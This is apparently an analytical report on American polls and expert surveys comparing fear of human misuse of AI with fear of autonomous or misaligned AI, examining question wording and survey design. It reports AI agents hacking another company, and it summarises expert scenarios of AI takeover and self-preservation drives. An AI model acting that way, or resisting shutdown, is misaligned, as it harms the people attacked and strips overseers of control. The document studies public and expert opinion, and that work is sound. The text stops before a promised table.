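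AI Policy Institute's *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI* reports a survey of 1,114 people about AI systems that could do both good and harm. Thirty-three per cent would never allow a system that could extend human life but also create biological weapons. Fifty-one per cent would never allow one that wrote elegant prose but could also send scam emails. None of the June questions mentioned terrorists, and the closest was the one about biological weapons, which terrorists might want.

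Each question set a harm against a benefit, so those two figures alone can't show whether voters fear fraudsters more than people who spread plague. Most people value longer lives more than elegant prose, and a voter could consider biological weapons far worse than scams and still accept the first system and reject the second.

American voters who rated 18 scenarios in 2023 thought terrorists were more likely to use AI weapons than weapons of mass destruction.

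### Politicians and armies at home

Some of the people Americans distrust with AI hold office in their own country. In August 2025, Reuters and the polling company Ipsos found that 77 per cent of Americans worried that somebody could use AI to stir up political chaos. Lange and Alper, who reported the poll for Reuters, illustrated what the technology can do with an AI-generated video that President Trump had posted a month earlier, showing an arrest of Barack Obama that never happened.

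In the same poll, 67 per cent said that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would be unable to control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). Worry about political chaos, a form of misuse, was 10 points higher, but people could worry about chaos if they merely thought it possible, whereas agreeing with the other statement meant predicting that control would fail. "Unpredictable consequences" could also include mass unemployment or a new kind of crime.

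Forty-eight per cent said the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike, while 24 per cent said it should allow this. Some of those opposed may have distrusted the military, and others may have feared that the software would choose the wrong target. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that 49 per cent of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the US military to develop AI in the public's interest, more than in almost any other institution.

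### Where careless companies belong

A company misuses AI when it intends harm, such as by having an AI system cheat its customers. Most complaints about AI companies are about something other than intentional harm. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports another Reuters/Ipsos poll, from September 2026, in which 73 per cent of 1,277 American adults worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, with a margin of error of 3 points. Reuters mentions no question about how the harm would happen.

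A company that skips its safety checks may let through either misuse or autonomous harm, so negligence doesn't belong to either category. The two categories differ in whether anybody meant to cause the disaster, while negligence concerns who should have prevented it.

The 73 per cent must include people with each of these fears, and other polls give some idea of how they might divide. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 62 per cent of registered voters said that AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. If the same shares held in a single sample, at least

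73 + 62 − 100 = 35 per cent

would both distrust the companies' precautions and believe that AI could escape control. The real overlap is probably larger, since people who worry about one AI danger tend to worry about others. The two polls covered different populations, though, so 35 is only a rough minimum.

The September respondents also had reasons to think of AI acting on its own. OpenAI had revealed over the summer that its agents had hacked another company, and 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown and stricter safety standards. Yet the share of voters who thought AI could get out of control was about the same in October 2026 as in August 2025. That share should have risen if the summer's events had turned a general distrust of companies into a fear of rogue AI.

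Many Americans distrust AI companies' motives as well as their competence. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,690 adults about regulations the AI industry had proposed. Forty-three per cent thought the proposals were mainly for the companies' benefit, 9 per cent thought they were mainly to protect the public, 15 per cent saw both motives equally, and 33 per cent were unsure. In CBS News and Quinnipiac polls that September, people doubted that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves, and most had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. People who think a company puts profit first will expect it to skimp on safety, but they won't necessarily expect it to attack anyone deliberately.

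"Companies" is also a broad label. In a 2018 survey, 44 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to develop AI, but more than four in ten had no confidence at all in Facebook. Facebook's chief executive had testified before Congress two months earlier about the leak of users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

### Blame for the maker as well as the user

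Americans tend to hold companies responsible even when somebody else intends the harm. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the American advocacy group Demand Progress, reports a poll of 2,000 adults. Fifty-nine per cent said that people harmed by faulty or illegal AI recommendations should be able to claim damages from the AI's developers or whoever deployed it. Twenty per cent preferred Congress to protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon".

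That example shows that the same harm can count as intended or unintended, because the person who built the weapon intended the attack but the company did not. The question was also lopsided, since only the option that favoured companies mentioned such an alarming case. With fairer wording, more than 20 per cent would probably have chosen that option.

The AI Policy Institute's polls had similar results. In its poll on systems that could do both good and harm, 69 per cent supported holding developers accountable for preventing misuse, leaks of their code and harm to bystanders, and 6 per cent opposed it. In June 2026, 78 per cent chose compulsory safeguards against both bioweapons and AI that evades human control, while 8 per cent chose the alternative of making AI users solely responsible for illegal acts.

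This habit of blaming the maker affects how to read the split of 52 to 33 in Quinnipiac's forced choice, since some of those who answered "humans" may have been thinking of companies that rush out unsafe agents. Moving such people to the other answer would close the gap by two points for each point that moved, so the lead would disappear if they made up

(52 − 33) / 2 = 9.5 per cent

of the sample, or a little under one in five of those who chose humans. Some errors may also have gone the other way, for example if a respondent chose autonomous agents while thinking of a criminal who sets an agent loose on a bank.

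### The order of the four groups

No known survey has directly compared public fear of terrorists, hostile states, criminals, companies and autonomous AI. Anthropic's 2026 survey of Americans comes close. Criminal use, surveillance and terrorism all ranked above AI "going rogue" on its list of 20 harms. But the list ranks harms rather than who causes them, and surveillance could be carried out by a government, a company or an individual.

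The public seems to consider criminals the most likely to misuse AI. Scams ranked second among Clearer Thinking's 16 concerns, and Germans rated misuse by criminals as the riskiest of 71 prospects and nearly the most likely. Terrorists would probably rank first for the harm they could do, since American voters put both terrorist scenarios among the four worst. A poll that asks about worry could produce either order, depending on whether respondents are thinking about likelihood or harm.

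Government surveillance ranked above out-of-control AI as a fear in 2018 and again in 2025, although the governments might be foreign or American. The evidence on foreign enemies is weaker, because the polls that name China and Russia never compared them with autonomous AI. Companies are the hardest to rank. The power they might gain ranked somewhat above loss of control on Clearer Thinking's list and level with it in Bryson Gillette's poll, but no pollster has measured fear of corporate carelessness separately from fear of the misuse or rogue AI it might allow.

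A single poll could settle how the public ranks these threats. It would describe the same disaster to everyone, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity for a month, but randomly vary whether the attacker was a criminal gang, a terrorist group, a foreign government or an AI agent that a company had released without enough testing.

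## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of people who named or feared AI acting on its own ranged from 8 to 70 per cent across polls. The table shows the items closest to human misuse and to AI acting on its own in eleven samples, with some wordings shortened. Respondents were American unless otherwise noted.

| Poll | Date | Format | Misuse (%) | Autonomous AI (%) |
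|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Sept 2026 | Forced choice, greater concern | AI used by humans to harm humanity: 52 | Autonomous AI agents: 33 |
| CBS News | Sept 2026 | Separate ratings of worry | People using AI models to harm others: a larger majority | AI models acting on their own to harm people: a majority |
| Bryson Gillette | Oct 2025 | Separate ratings, good reason not to develop AI | Military surveillance and automated weapons: 61 | AI pursuing its goals in harmful ways: 64 |
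| Reuters/Ipsos | Aug 2025 | Separate questions, worry and agreement | AI used to stir up political chaos: 77 | Unpredictable consequences beyond human control: 67 |
| Civiqs | Apr–Aug 2025 | Open-ended, main concern only | Malicious use: 14 | AI becoming autonomous: 8 |
| Pew Research Center | June 2025 | Open-ended, several reasons allowed | Bad purposes: 11 | AI taking over: 9 |
| British government, American sample | Oct 2023 | Separate ratings of worry | Attacks on infrastructure: 69 | Losing control of power-seeking AI: 63 |
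| British government, British sample | 2023 | Separate ratings of worry | Attacks on infrastructure: 70 | Losing control of power-seeking AI: 61 |
| British government, British sample | 2023 | Pick-list, up to three of nine | Cybercrime and terrorism: 23 | Humans losing control: 34 |
| AI Policy Institute | 2023 | Separate ratings of concern | Somebody creating a bioweapon: 75 | AI acting against human values: 70 |
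| Public First | Mar 2023 | Pick-list, several allowed | More dangerous military robots: 34 | AI trying to take over: 30 |

Misuse leads in nine of the eleven rows. Autonomous AI leads in the other two, but only the British pick-list shows a clear lead, since the 3-point gap in Bryson Gillette's poll is close to the margin of error. The question format changes the size of the shares much more than their order, and it also changes the gap between the two dangers. When people rated both, the number worried about autonomous AI was about 90 per cent of the number worried about misuse. The equivalent figure was 63 per cent in Quinnipiac's forced choice and 57 per cent in Civiqs' typed answers.

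Comparing polls like this is risky because they differ in more than their wording. In April 2023 YouGov asked two samples the same question about a six-month pause in AI development within two weeks, and support was 69 per cent in the first and 61 per cent in the second. The first poll came shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause, and in the second, different questions came before this one.

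The second poll also contained a proper experiment. YouGov gave random thirds of its 1,000 respondents different versions of the question. Fifty-seven per cent supported a pause when the question gave no arguments, 61 per cent when it quoted the signatories' fears, and 60 per cent when it quoted their critics as well. So identical words produced a gap of 8 points between two polls, while three different wordings in one poll were at most 4 points apart. With about 333 people per version, the margin of error for a difference is roughly

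1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 333) ≈ 7 points,

so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Apart from this test and an experiment on human-like language, most of the evidence on how wording affects opinion of AI comes from setting one poll beside another.

### Likely, possible or concerning

More people agree that AI endangers humanity when the statement is weaker. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, in which 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos instead asked adults about risk, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The table adds two polls with weaker statements.

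| What respondents said | When | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction because of AI is likely | May–June 2026 | 27 |
| There is a high risk of human extinction | October 2026 | 33 |
| AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk | October 2026 | 62 |
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | September 2026 | 73 |

The change of verb can't explain all of the rise from 27 to 73 per cent. The outcomes also become milder down the table, since something can threaten survival without ending it, and The Argument polled voters before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

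YouGov's second poll of April 2023 allows a cleaner comparison, because the same people rated both likelihood and concern. Forty-four per cent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, and almost the same share, 46 per cent, were at least somewhat concerned that it would. The gap was much larger for an act of God, and in the opposite direction from what the 2026 polls suggest. Sixty-two per cent thought this was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 per cent were concerned. Some respondents may have expected an act of God to end humanity but accepted the prospect.

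A deadline seems to matter more. Later that month, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a set period. It estimated that 9 per cent of the population thought this at least moderately likely within ten years and 22 per cent within fifty. YouGov's 44 per cent had no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of the year 3000. (The answer "moderately likely" may also have sounded stronger than YouGov's "somewhat likely".)

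Because "concerned" is ambiguous, Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. Seventy-two per cent worried only a little or not at all, even though this question covered every kind of harm.

The Argument's poll gives another reason to doubt that such answers run deep. Only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25 per cent both thought extinction likely and left AI out. That leaves about 2 per cent of the sample who thought extinction likely and did name AI, or

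2 / 27 ≈ 7 per cent

of everyone who thought it likely. They were hardly more inclined to name AI than voters in general. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they don't see its effects in their own lives. Prices or health care may simply have taken both places, though, since voters could choose only two issues.

A question's verb affects the split between misuse and autonomous AI only if it changes answers about one danger more than the other. The German survey suggests that it does, since criminal misuse and loss of control were about 50 points apart when people were asked what they expected, but only 11 points apart when they were asked about risk. So asking Americans which danger is more likely would probably give misuse a bigger lead than Quinnipiac found by asking which concerned them more. Asking which would be worse could reverse the order.

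### Sentences without a culprit

In July 2023, 86 per cent of 1,001 American voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll*. The statement doesn't specify who or what would be responsible, so the figure can't be counted as fear of autonomous AI. If it could, it would be the highest in the first table, 11 points above the institute's own figure for bioweapons. The word "accidentally" excludes a terrorist's plan, but it covers the frozen sensor that releases chlorine, the company that launches an agent too early, and the agent that cuts off a hospital's electricity to keep a data centre running. The word "could" also means that respondents only had to think such an accident was possible, so someone who put the chance at one in a million could agree.

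Other wordings imply that a person is involved but don't say who. The Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, which Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) also reports, asked 4,446 adults whether they worried that AI "could be used" to stir up political chaos. This describes misuse, but respondents could have been picturing a foreign intelligence service, a candidate's own campaign or a teenager with a video app.

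The ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of October 2026 included an item that is harder to classify: 73 per cent saw a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems". The phrase can also describe people hacking with AI, just as people commonly say that a drone killed somebody when they know a soldier fired the missile. A respondent who remembered OpenAI's agents would have pictured AI acting on its own, while one who thought of a criminal gang would have pictured people using AI as a tool. Whether the item is counted as autonomous AI or human misuse could change which danger appears to worry Americans more.

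Naming a culprit in the question narrows the scenario, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the share of people who expect it. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, in which nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43 per cent thought it very likely.

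Naming a cause may even raise concern. In its second poll, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race before it mentioned any particular cause, and 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, though anyone concerned about that should also be concerned about the human race ending at all. YouGov attributes the discrepancy to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more probable than a vague one that includes it. But it didn't assign the two questions at random, so the earlier questions may also have made respondents more anxious.

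If naming a cause works this way for AI, a pollster who asks about "terrorists using AI to make a virus" and "AI acting on its own" gives misuse an advantage. The first phrase names the culprit and the weapon, while the second leaves respondents to imagine what the AI would do.

CBS News may also have named a culprit in its September 2026 poll. Its article on the poll says that most Americans worry about people using AI models to harm others, but the summary of its video *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* says that a large portion believe other countries could use them to harm humans. The video summary may refer to a separate question. If it loosely describes the same question, the CBS result is partly about foreign enemies and is weaker evidence of worry about criminals at home.

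### "Under human control"

In October 2026, the Associated Press and NORC found that about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. This doesn't necessarily show a widespread fear of rogue AI, because the respondents quoted in the Los Angeles Times report of the poll had worries quite different from one another.

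Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, brought up *Terminator*, in which, as he put it, robots "came back and killed everybody". For him, control could mean being able to stop the machines. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher from Utah, complained that the government would let AI companies do whatever they wanted. If she had the companies in mind when she answered, control would mean power over the owners of AI, including owners whose systems work exactly as they intended. (Neither was explaining an answer to this particular question, so these readings are guesses.)

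A third reading of human control over AI is that people should keep making their own decisions. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 62 per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Someone with this worry would want AI under human control even if no AI system ever resisted an order and no company ever abused AI.

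The phrase "on its own" can mislead in the same way. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from New Mexico, told the Associated Press that once a technology gets going, "it progresses fast on its own". She was talking about the pace of the technology, which didn't bother her. A researcher who had only those words could easily have counted her among those who fear autonomous AI.

The question was also about what the government should do, so it measured priorities more than fear. People can think it extremely important to prevent a disaster without expecting one. Respondents could also rate every goal highly, since they didn't have to choose among them. They were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under control, and most also gave high importance to economic growth and to limiting harm to the environment.

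### Nuclear war and pandemics on the same list

Far fewer people pick AI as a likely cause of human extinction when they must choose from a list than when they rate each cause separately. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens in August 2025 to select up to three of the most likely causes. Fifty-five per cent selected nuclear war, 34 per cent climate change, 26 per cent a pandemic, 22 per cent an asteroid and 16 per cent "Robots / artificial intelligence". When YouGov's poll that month had respondents rate each cause separately, 44 per cent thought AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity. Rethink Priorities allowed only one answer in 2023, and estimated that 42 per cent of Americans would pick nuclear war, 8 per cent a pandemic and 4 per cent AI.

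The figures of 4, 16 and 44 per cent are therefore compatible. Somebody who puts nuclear war first, climate change second and a pandemic third has no tick left for AI, however likely they think it is. The ticks in the 2025 poll add up to 208 per 100 respondents, and 10 of those 100 answered "don't know", so the others used about

208 / 90 ≈ 2.3

ticks each. Many people must have run out.

Competition from other risks may even change which party looks more worried about AI. In 2025, 18 per cent of Republicans and 12 per cent of Democrats selected AI, a gap that could be due to chance once weighting is taken into account. Rethink Priorities had found the same order in 2023, at 6 and 3 per cent. But when the October 2026 poll asked about AI separately, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Climate change probably explains much of this. In 2025,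 56 per cent of Democrats made it one of their three choices, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans, and Rethink Priorities suggests that some Republicans who passed over climate change chose AI instead. Politics may also have played a part, since by late 2026 President Trump was calling warnings about AI a "hoax".

These lists also don't separate misuse from autonomous AI. A respondent who expects a terrorist to design a virus with AI's help would probably tick "pandemic", and one who expects a general to trust a faulty AI warning of a missile attack would probably tick "nuclear war". YouGov lists "Robots / artificial intelligence" alongside zombies and aliens, as if AI itself were the attacker. The 16 per cent is therefore closer to a measure of autonomous AI than of all AI risks, and misuse is likely to be counted under other headings. How much is unknown, because YouGov didn't ask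 people who ticked nuclear war how they thought the war would start.

All nine risks on the 2023 British list came from AI, so people could not choose nuclear war or asteroids. That may help explain why 34 per cent of Britons picked loss of control, although Britons and Americans may differ, and extinction is a much more extreme outcome than loss of control.

### What came just before

An earlier question can change how people answer the next one, as the question about President Bush did in 2008. In April 2023, YouGov's critics suspected something similar in its first poll, in which 20,810 adults answered three questions. The first was whether AI would overtake human intelligence. The second, about a pause, mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". The third was how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, and 19 per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned.

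For the second poll, YouGov dropped the question about intelligence and moved the pause to the end. Respondents first said how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and a million years. They then rated AI alongside eight other causes, and the 10 per cent who thought AI could not end humanity skipped the question about concern. This time 18 per cent were very concerned and 28 per cent somewhat concerned, so the total was again 46 per cent.

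The match is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that order has no effect, because YouGov changed several things at once and their effects could have cancelled out. Removing the mention of profound risks should have calmed people, while questions about the end of humanity may have alarmed them.

Question order could affect a comparison of misuse and autonomous AI, because respondents may use their first rating as a yardstick for the second. A respondent who rates criminal misuse 8 out of 10 and is then asked about rogue AI may give it 7 to show that she considers it less urgent, even though she would have given it 8 if it had come first. Pollsters can swap the order for half of the sample to cancel this out.

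### Describing AI as if it were a person

Comparing polls suggests that describing AI in human-like terms can greatly change people's answers. In January 2023 Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9 per cent of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that description and estimated the share at 48 per cent. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's phrase may have made people imagine hostile machines, but it also offered more answer options than Monmouth and is unsure what caused the difference.

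An experiment on anthropomorphic language found almost no effect. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited 900 Americans with no background in computing through the online platform Prolific and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about it.

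Four groups read neutral explanations of either large language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. For each subject, the researchers wrote one version that described AI in human-like terms and a plain version, and randomly assigned participants to one of them. The plain version replaced verbs such as "think" and described AI as a tool instead of an actor. For example, it said that companies use algorithms to make predictions, instead of saying that recommendation systems "make predictions". A fifth group of 97 read unedited articles about catastrophic risks.

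To measure fear of losing control, the researchers had people agree or disagree with statements on a five-point scale. Average agreement changed by −0.29 and −0.75 in the two groups with human-like texts, and by −0.41 and −0.69 in the two with plain texts. The effect of human-like language is the difference between the averages of these changes,

(−0.29 − 0.75) / 2 − (−0.41 − 0.69) / 2 = 0.03,

on a scale whose ends are 4 points apart. Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers were about seven times as probable if human-like language had no effect as they were if it had an effect of the size the researchers considered plausible.

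Participants also ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for a harm, such as a chatbot's wrong answer about allergies that nearly kills a customer. The evidence against an effect was about as strong for these rankings. On average, participants ranked users as the most responsible and AI systems as the least, both before and after the reading.

For texts about language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. Agreement fell 0.12 points less among readers of the human-like version than among readers of the plain one, a difference that could be due to chance. The texts about language models matter most for polls because most people now think of chatbots when a pollster says "AI".

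The technology people had just read about affected their answers more than how the text described it. Agreement that humans might lose control fell by an average of 0.35 points among people who had read about language models and 0.72 points among those who had read about recommendation systems. The difference of 0.37 points has a margin of error of about 0.1, estimated from the spread of answers implied by the paper's significance tests. "Autonomous AI agents", "AI models" and "AI" may therefore draw different answers because they bring different technologies to mind, even if they all make AI sound equally human.

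Agreement fell in every group, even the one that had read about catastrophes, probably because the later statements were harder to accept. On loss of control, people first judged whether AI systems can influence opinions and, after reading, whether humans might become unable to turn such systems off.

The experiment tested a single reading, so years of headlines about what AI "wants" could still have an effect. It also changed the text people read before the questions, not the wording of the questions. Both versions of the text gave the same facts, whereas Monmouth told people that computers can think for themselves, which is a claim about what AI can do.

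### "AI" against "people using AI"

Hou and colleagues changed "the model performs a task" to "the model is used to perform a task", which is close to the contrast between AI acting on its own and people using it. But their neutral texts described how the technology works, and they often changed the verb in the same sentence. None of the polls in the first table randomly varied whether AI or a person caused the harm while keeping everything else the same.

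Such a test could ask random quarters of a sample how worried they were about a power cut in a large city. One quarter would hear about AI cutting off the power, another about AI being used to cut it off, a third about people using AI to cut it off, and the last about AI cutting it off although nobody had told it to. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two versions when about 60 per cent are worried, the researchers would need

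(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 1,505

people for each version, or about 6,000 in all. That is five times the size of Quinnipiac's sample, and weighting would push the number higher. A sample of 1,500 would be enough to detect a difference of 10 points.

Researchers couldn't tell from the percentages alone how people understood the first version. If 60 per cent of respondents worried about people using AI to cut off the power, and 60 per cent worried about AI doing it unprompted, the same figure for "AI cutting off the power" would fit either reading. The researchers would also have to ask respondents who or what they had pictured.

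A second sample could answer Quinnipiac's forced-choice question with different labels, half choosing between humans and "autonomous AI agents" and half between humans and "AI acting on its own". A random half of the sample could also receive a definition from Hou and colleagues' questionnaire. Before the first statements about losing control, that questionnaire defined "AI system" as the behaviour of the system alone, whatever its developers or operators intended. Comparing answers with and without the definition would show how many people choose humans because they are thinking of a careless company, and how many still choose humans when company carelessness is excluded.

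## How AI researchers weigh misuse against misalignment

AI researchers disagree about whether misuse or misalignment is the greater danger. Researchers who publish machine-learning papers are more concerned about several kinds of misuse than about AI with the wrong goals. Specialists in AI safety and governance are almost equally worried about misuse, war and several forms of misalignment. Researchers seem to give loss of control more weight when asked about human extinction than when asked about serious harm in general, but no survey has measured that change directly.

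### What machine-learning authors find most concerning

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed people who publish machine-learning papers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited people who had published at any of six leading venues the year before. They kept the invitation vague so that opinions about AI risk would not affect who took part. About 15 per cent, or 2,778 people, replied.

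Of these, 1,345 rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The table shows the five scenarios that the most respondents said deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern (%) |
|---|---|
| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 86 |
| Manipulation of large-scale public opinion | 79 |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73 |
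| Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations | 73 |
| Worse economic inequality | 71 |

The first four scenarios are wholly or mainly misuse. Two others were about AI with the wrong goals, and neither reached the top five. Since every scenario drew more than 30 per cent, each of these two drew between 30 and 71 per cent. Americans who rated Clearer Thinking's 16 concerns produced a similar order, also putting misinformation first and superintelligence well down the list.

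*AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objected that the worries were "in all the wrong places", with deepfakes at the top. It suggested that researchers may have been expressing concern for social reasons rather than judging what was likely. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the answers don't show whether researchers thought a scenario likely or disastrous. Adding "substantial" to "extreme" also hides which scenario worried a researcher more, since someone with substantial concern about deepfakes and extreme concern about AI with the wrong goals counts once towards each.

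Many AI researchers apparently consider misalignment a serious problem that can wait. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 54 per cent of those who read a short argument for the danger called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But only 31 per cent thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems, and 30 per cent thought it less valuable.

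### Extinction, with and without a cause

The same survey asked about human extinction in three ways, and each respondent saw only one version. When the question was how likely "future AI advances" were to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2. When it was how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to do so, the median was 10 per cent and the mean 19.4. (The third version repeated the first with a limit of 100 years, and its mean was 14.4.)

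These answers can't all be right. Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The margin of error for the difference between the two means is about

1.96 × √(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) ≈ 2.3 points,

and the actual difference is 3.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. YouGov's respondents made the same kind of mistake about nuclear weapons.

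The figures may show only that researchers readily accept a story about loss of control once somebody mentions it, though taken literally they would mean that loss of control accounts for the whole risk of extinction from AI. AI Impacts did not test a version about terrorists or governments, which might have raised the estimates just as much.

AI Impacts conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The most quoted result again concerns extinction rather than the named scenarios, so it doesn't show whether researchers now rank AI with the wrong goals higher among those scenarios. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the median answer to the general question doubled from 5 to 10 per cent.

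The median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when only a few people change their answers, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. The means changed much less. Across all three versions, the average, weighted by the number of answers, rose from about 16.6 per cent in 2023 to 18.2 per cent in 2024. With 2,637 answers in 2023 and 1,489 in 2024, the margin of error for the change is about 1.5 points, so the rise of 1.6 points is barely larger than chance would produce.

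The response rate also fell, to 10 per cent. Portfolio adds that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. These researchers may know the newest systems best, and many have a financial interest in those systems.

### Five routes to an existential catastrophe

Specialists in AI risk give different answers. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote in August 2020 to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations that work on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and to say how likely each of several routes was to have caused it.

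Three of the routes involve misalignment. In the first, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes powerful enough to take over the world. In the second, many AI systems that seek influence gradually gain it, until people can't recover from a wave of failures. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or reported satisfaction, and slowly steer the world away from what people value. The fourth route is a war between humans that AI has made worse, and the fifth is any other intentional misuse of AI.

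The median answer was between 10 and 12 per cent for each route and 20 per cent for some other scenario. (Medians don't have to add up to 100.) So the specialists as a group thought misuse outside war was about as likely a cause as a hostile superintelligence.

Adding the routes together would put misalignment ahead of misuse by about three to two, but the result depends on how many routes the list splits each danger into, as with the lists the public chose from.

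The researchers also disagreed considerably, despite the similar medians. A median of 11 per cent could come from a group in which nearly half say 1 per cent and nearly half say 40. The scenarios also overlap, since a war might start because a misaligned system misled a general. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* therefore describes the results only as "signposts" to what people find most plausible.

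Surveys of different groups may disagree because people who choose to work on AI safety were probably worried before they started. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey of 550 experts from 2012 to 2014. Those in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 per cent, while those in ordinary technical research put it at around 7 per cent. But specialists have also read more of the arguments. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 9 per cent among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5 per cent among those who had thought little about it. This could be because thinking about the danger makes people more worried, or because worried people think about it more.

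### A tool or an agent

Much of the disagreement may stem from different expectations about future AI systems. Researchers who expect a tool will focus on how people might misuse it, while those who expect an agent with its own goals must also consider danger from the AI itself. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief along these lines, which he calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

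Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average answers to four of them.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
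| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Safety researchers and academics differ by only about a third of a point on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but by 1.6 points on whether people could always turn it off. They therefore seem to disagree more about whether an AI system's resistance would succeed than about whether it would resist.

This is limited evidence about safety researchers. Apparently only seven of them answered, since their averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh. Most came through one fellowship programme in Cambridge, to which Field also belonged. If their answers to the statement about turning AI off varied as much as everyone else's, their average would have a margin of error of about 1 point, still less than the gap.

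The clusters are also looser than their names suggest. Field drew a link between two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of that size means that one belief accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Many experts must hold beliefs from both camps. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent that such risks are overstated, so at least

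77 + 43 − 100 = 20 per cent

agreed with both.

Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about safety research. Only 21 per cent of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. He concludes that explaining such concepts better would help. It might, but the survey can't show that it would change anyone's mind, because people who already think the danger is imaginary have little reason to learn the terms.

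### Weapons and misalignment on one scale

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison of misuse and misalignment. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings with their reasons, see one another's anonymous answers, and can then revise their own. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in three rounds covering 24 risks.

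For the risks they knew about, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The table gives their average estimates both if organisations and governments carry on as they are and if they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

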